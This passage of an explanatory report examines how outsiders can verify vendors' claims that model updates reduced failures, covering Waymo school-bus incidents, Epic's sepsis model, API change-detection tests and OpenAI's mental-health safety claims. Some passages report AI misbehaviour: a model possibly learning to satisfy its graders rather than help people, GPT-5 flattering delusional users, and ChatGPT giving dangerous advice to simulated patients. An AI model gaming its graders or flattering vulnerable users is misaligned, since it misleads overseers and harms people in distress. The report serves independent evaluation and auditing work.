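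The size of that majority is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. It also reports that the filing lists eight citations from Austin, fewer than the 19 the district documented, and does not explain the difference.

Most of the incidents could have come after the remedy date even if the fix greatly reduced their rate, because the later period was probably longer. Suppose NHTSA's count ran from mid-September 2025, when the faulty release had spread through the fleet, to late May 2026. That period would include about 46 school days before the end of the fix's rollout and 114 after it. If the daily rate had then fallen by half, about 55% of the incidents would still have come after the fix. Waymo was also entering new cities,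 including San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in February, which would have added to the later total. A majority after the fix would be more worrying if NHTSA's count began before September.

Austin's record, by contrast, shows 19 known violations before the end of the rollout and seven after it. Most of the later incidents in NHTSA's count therefore probably happened elsewhere or came from reports that did not lead to a citation in Austin. Cities without cameras on their buses would have few citations to compare.

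In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. Nobody outside the company seems to have verified this. If the citation record is complete, it is better evidence of progress than anything from the first months after the update. At the first winter's rate of about one violation every ten school days, Austin alone would have recorded about ten violations in the roughly 100 school days between late March and early November. But citations cover only violations that someone detected and ticketed, and an improvement that began in spring may be due more to later changes than to the November 2025 fix.

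The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recalls concern cars that enter closed freeway lanes and cars that must follow police hand signals at intersections. Waymo has not linked either problem to school buses.

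## Checking vendors' claims from outside

Cameras on Austin's school buses let the school district count failures independently of Waymo. Few customers have a similar source of data. A hospital that buys a prediction model, or a company that rents a language model, usually learns of an improvement from the vendor, which also chose the test, ran it and decided what to publish. How much outsiders can check depends on what the vendor discloses and whether they can run the model themselves.

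### What a checker needs

Suppose a vendor of fraud software announces that its latest version misses 70% fewer bursts of purchases on stolen cards. The table lists the evidence an outsider needs to check this claim, and what they can still conclude from it if one item is missing.

| Missing item | What the checker can still conclude |
|---|---|
| Definition of the failure | Some count fell, but nobody else can repeat the count |
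| Raw counts | The recorded failure rate fell, possibly by chance |
| Exposure | There were fewer failures, possibly because thieves attempted fewer bursts |
| Version dates | Failures fell at some point, which may have been before the update |
| The old version | How often the new version fails, but not whether it improved |
| Cases the vendor did not choose | The new version does better on the vendor's own cases |

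Raw counts matter because a 70% fall could be from 10 misses to 3 or from 1,000 to 300. If exposure stayed the same, the 95% interval for the rate ratio is 0.08 to 1.09 with the small counts, which includes 1, meaning no change. With the large counts, it is 0.26 to 0.34.

A checker who can run both versions on their own cases can produce most of this evidence without the vendor's help. The checker needs access to the old version, which a vendor may withdraw when it releases the new one.

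Version dates should include the end of a rollout as well as the start. Anthropic deployed its fix for Claude's misrouted requests on 4 September 2025, but the rollout to Amazon's cloud service took until 18 September. Someone who tested Claude there on 10 September could have concluded that the fix had failed when it had not yet arrived.

Sometimes outsiders can't tell which version of a model they are testing. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.5 Flash and ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro through their consumer websites, which showed each model's name but not its exact version. If a company changes the model and keeps the name, a researcher who repeats the test may be comparing two versions without knowing it.

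### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems makes medical records software for hospitals. One of its products estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the estimate is high. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Outside researchers published tests of the Epic sepsis model from 2021 onwards, and it performed poorly at several hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives ROC AUC scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in these tests, the lowest being slightly worse than chance. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

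One suspected cause was that the first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They obtained Epic's own results in a video call with the company.

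| Source of the ROC AUC | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's tests at three sites | – | 0.83–0.86 |
| Earlier outside tests | 0.47–0.83 | – |
| Wong and colleagues, same patients for both versions | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

The outside results broadly support Epic's figures for the second version. Its scores were higher than Epic reported at two of the four health systems and slightly lower at one. The comparison between versions is also unusually good because both scored the same patients under the same conditions, as the hospitals kept running the first version in the background after the second took over the alerts. The second version did better at every site.

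But parts of the test favoured the second version. Each health system had tuned it on its own past patients, whereas the first version used fixed coefficients, so the gain reflects both a new model and local training. Wong and colleagues can't say how the second version would perform without that tuning. They also note that live alerts may have led doctors to order more of the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case in the data. Only the second version could benefit from this, because the first version's alerts were silent. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

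A more important limit is that, for both versions, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. Epic recommends ignoring the second version's scores during that hour if no blood count is available, because they are unreliable. This restriction does not apply to the first version.

The table shows the second version's results at the alert threshold that caught 60% of the remaining sepsis cases. The last column gives that percentage with the excluded cases counted as missed.

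| Health system | ROC AUC | Alerted patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alert. But a hospital that read only the 60% figure would expect the model to catch more cases than it does.

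The measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. The figures above treat a whole hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the ROC AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. A vendor could truthfully publish either set of results.

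Wong and colleagues suggest that the second version is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that develops in hospital. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest scores and the most cases that began in the emergency department. A hospital's score could therefore rise just because it admitted more patients who already had sepsis. To find out whether an update had reduced a particular failure, such as missing sepsis that develops late in a stay, the hospital would have to count those cases separately.

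The test also provides no evidence about the hospitals that never updated. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version was trained on Sepsis-3, the standard clinical definition. Wong and colleagues used the same definition to evaluate it. A hospital that defines sepsis differently may get different results.

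### Tracking a hosted model with fixed prompts

Customers who use a hosted language model through an application programming interface (API) cannot inspect its weights, but they can check whether it has changed by sending the same prompts at regular intervals. Because the prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or the software around it.

*ChatLog* (2023) put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT every month and a smaller set every day. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved substantially.

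A model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. A score of 51% is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the numbers were prime. Such a model could still be able to test a number properly when prompted differently. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

A tester can separate the two explanations by trying several prompt wordings on both versions, including some written for the new one. If one of the wordings restores the old accuracy on the new version, the model still has the ability. Even then, a company whose software sends a fixed prompt will keep seeing the failure until somebody rewrites the prompt.

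Comparing accuracy also requires many questions with known answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, instead uses a two-sample test, like the tests for input drift. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times, and tests whether they come from the same distribution. The test uses a version of MMD that compares answers by counting the positions at which their text differs, so the tester doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

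*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to companies that resell access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, one reseller's answers labelled GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from those of OpenAI's own service. Passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the model could still differ on prompts that nobody tried.

### Cheaper tests for a silent change

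Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test cheap enough to run every hour. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, meaning the natural logarithms of their probabilities. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests and calculates

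S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first week and −0.6, −1.4 and −2.5 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.23. As with MMD, randomly reshuffling the samples shows whether chance could explain this value.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three tests on small language models that they had altered slightly by further training, adding noise or removing weights. They estimated the cost of hourly requests using assumed prices for GPT-4.1.

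| Test | ROC AUC for detecting a change | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The cost advantage is clear, but the first two accuracy scores have overlapping confidence intervals. All three tests had difficulty detecting small LoRA updates, which change the weights much less than full fine-tuning. A vendor could therefore use LoRA to make a minor correction that an outsider's test might miss.

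The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these changes were real. When asked about suspected changes, two providers declined to share details and two others did not reply. The researchers flagged none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints, but these were specific API models, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT stayed the same.

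Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output tokens. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. A model at the lowest temperature normally chooses its top token every time, but a border input can still produce either token, and even a slight change to the weights can break the tie.

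To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one reply. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests have a 75% chance of showing both. The tester later resends the prompts that were kept. If the model has not changed and the two tokens are still equally likely, ten requests have only a 0.2% chance of all returning the same token, so that result would be strong evidence of a change. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing tests with the same level of access, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

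Like drift detectors that use only inputs, all these tests can detect a difference but not whether it does harm. A new version that fixes an old failure can trigger the same alarm as one that reintroduces it. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using log probabilities as a cheap first check, followed by larger tests when it raises an alarm. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to an unchanged model, although being caught could damage its reputation.

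### Faults that affect only some requests

Fixed prompts are less useful when a fault is intermittent, because a small test can easily miss it. One of the 2025 bugs Anthropic described misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. If requests were misrouted independently, a tester who sent 20 a day would have had a 15% chance of encountering the fault on a typical early day and a 97% chance at the peak rate.

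Users' experiences also varied. Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where it had failed. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

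One of the bugs resembled an earlier failure. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a related operation, which could also drop the most probable token. An outsider would have seen only that some answers were worse, because connecting the new bug to the old workaround required internal records. An outside test can therefore reveal that a failure has returned, but it often can't explain why.

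### OpenAI's claim about sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common in conversations involving signs of psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

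The 65% to 80% reduction comes from OpenAI's analysis of real ChatGPT conversations and is relative to the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. OpenAI does not say who or what graded those conversations. It also reports automated tests on difficult conversations and ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists from its own network. The table shows the reduction in undesired responses under each method. The automated figures follow from the published pass rates, such as a rise from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania.

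| Area | Real conversations, against August GPT-5 | Automated tests, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive evidence that the new model's answers were better, but they can't confirm the headline figure because they compare the new model with an older one. The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI recruited them, and some members of the same network had written ideal responses or advised on the project.

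The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the answers, and the tests used cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This selection puts the old model at a disadvantage. In an extreme example, two equally good models each fail 20% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 80%.

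Gains were smaller on the tests that existed before the August model launched. Unsafe answers fell by 47% on one self-harm test and 44% on another, compared with 90% and 95% on the two new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. The improvement may have been larger in the new areas because the old model did badly there. But OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad responses to train the model and to measure it, so the new model may have learned what the graders look for better than it learned to help people.

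The update also made some results worse. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. The pass rate on a test about extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

The estimate from real conversations avoids the problem of specially chosen cases, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI gives no counts of undesired responses and no failure rate before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different risks. OpenAI does estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 800 million weekly users its chief executive reported that month, this would be 1.2 million people a week.

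Those exposure estimates are uncertain too, because software has to find rare conversations among a huge number of ordinary ones. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures. If the software missed different kinds of conversation in August and October, the failure rate could appear to change even if the model had not.

OpenAI also made changes outside the model, such as expanding access to crisis hotlines and moving sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. It attributes the self-harm reduction to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so the figures can't show how much of the reduction came from further training. OpenAI doesn't credit drift detection with any of it.

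### What outside tests of ChatGPT found

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest outside test. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. The study included 14 conversations with each ChatGPT model through the ordinary website and 14 through the API.

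On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, measured by frequency and severity, though GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn on average. The difference supports OpenAI's general claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, but it doesn't test the change from August to October. The sample was also small, and the two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41.

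The API results do cover a similar period. Kirgis and colleagues compared their tests from early October with an earlier project's tests from mid-August, using the same 14 opening prompts and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in the test procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal.

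The reversal fits the timing of OpenAI's update. Kirgis and colleagues cannot establish that the update caused it, because outsiders don't know when OpenAI changed the API model. In October, GPT-5 behaved worse on the website than through the API, so the API result may overstate the improvement ordinary users experienced.

Other tests give mixed results. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored models out of 10 on simulated conversations. In the mental health conversations, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (8.95 against 8.03) but lower for safe advice (9.28 against 9.79). In a scenario about panic attacks, its advice score was 7.64, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's claim concerns a different model, but the result shows how a single measure of safety can hide a new failure.

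Later versions may also have lost some of the improvement. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) measured the share of harmful responses to prompts in three areas:

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

The study compared these models with another AI product, Ash, which had much lower rates. The study defined harm differently from OpenAI, so its percentages can't be compared with the 65% to 80%. Still, the same prompts produced more harmful answers from both later versions, which is a reason to repeat this kind of test after every release.

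OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) reports that a study by King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists found that ChatGPT-5 sometimes gave simulated patients dangerous advice. This finding shows that failures remained, but without results for the earlier version, it can't show whether they had become rarer.

None of these tests confirms or refutes the 65% to 80% figure. To check it properly, OpenAI could give independent clinicians access to both the August and October versions. The clinicians would write their own conversations and grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. To check the figure for real conversations, an auditor would also need a random sample of them, with strict protection for users' privacy. OpenAI again cited internal testing when it later introduced safety summaries, part of an effort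 to recognise risks that emerge gradually.

### What regulators require

In some areas, such as medical devices, a regulator examines planned updates in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes to a model, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

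The FDA reviews the plan as an outside check, but the manufacturer normally tests each update itself. A plan could require the manufacturer to retest old failures before every release. The FDA does not generally require an independent group to repeat those tests or to count failures afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Once its postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout their systems' lifetime, following a written plan. Providers will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, which can investigate and demand documents. Some high-risk systems will need an independent assessment before they go on sale. Providers remain responsible for routine monitoring after that, and the Act doesn't require an outsider to confirm a provider's claim that repeated failures have fallen.

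NIST's work on monitoring, including its 2025 workshops, imposes no legal duties. A customer who wants independent evidence could instead ask for a contract that requires notice of every version change, continued access to the old version for a few months, and the right to publish test results.
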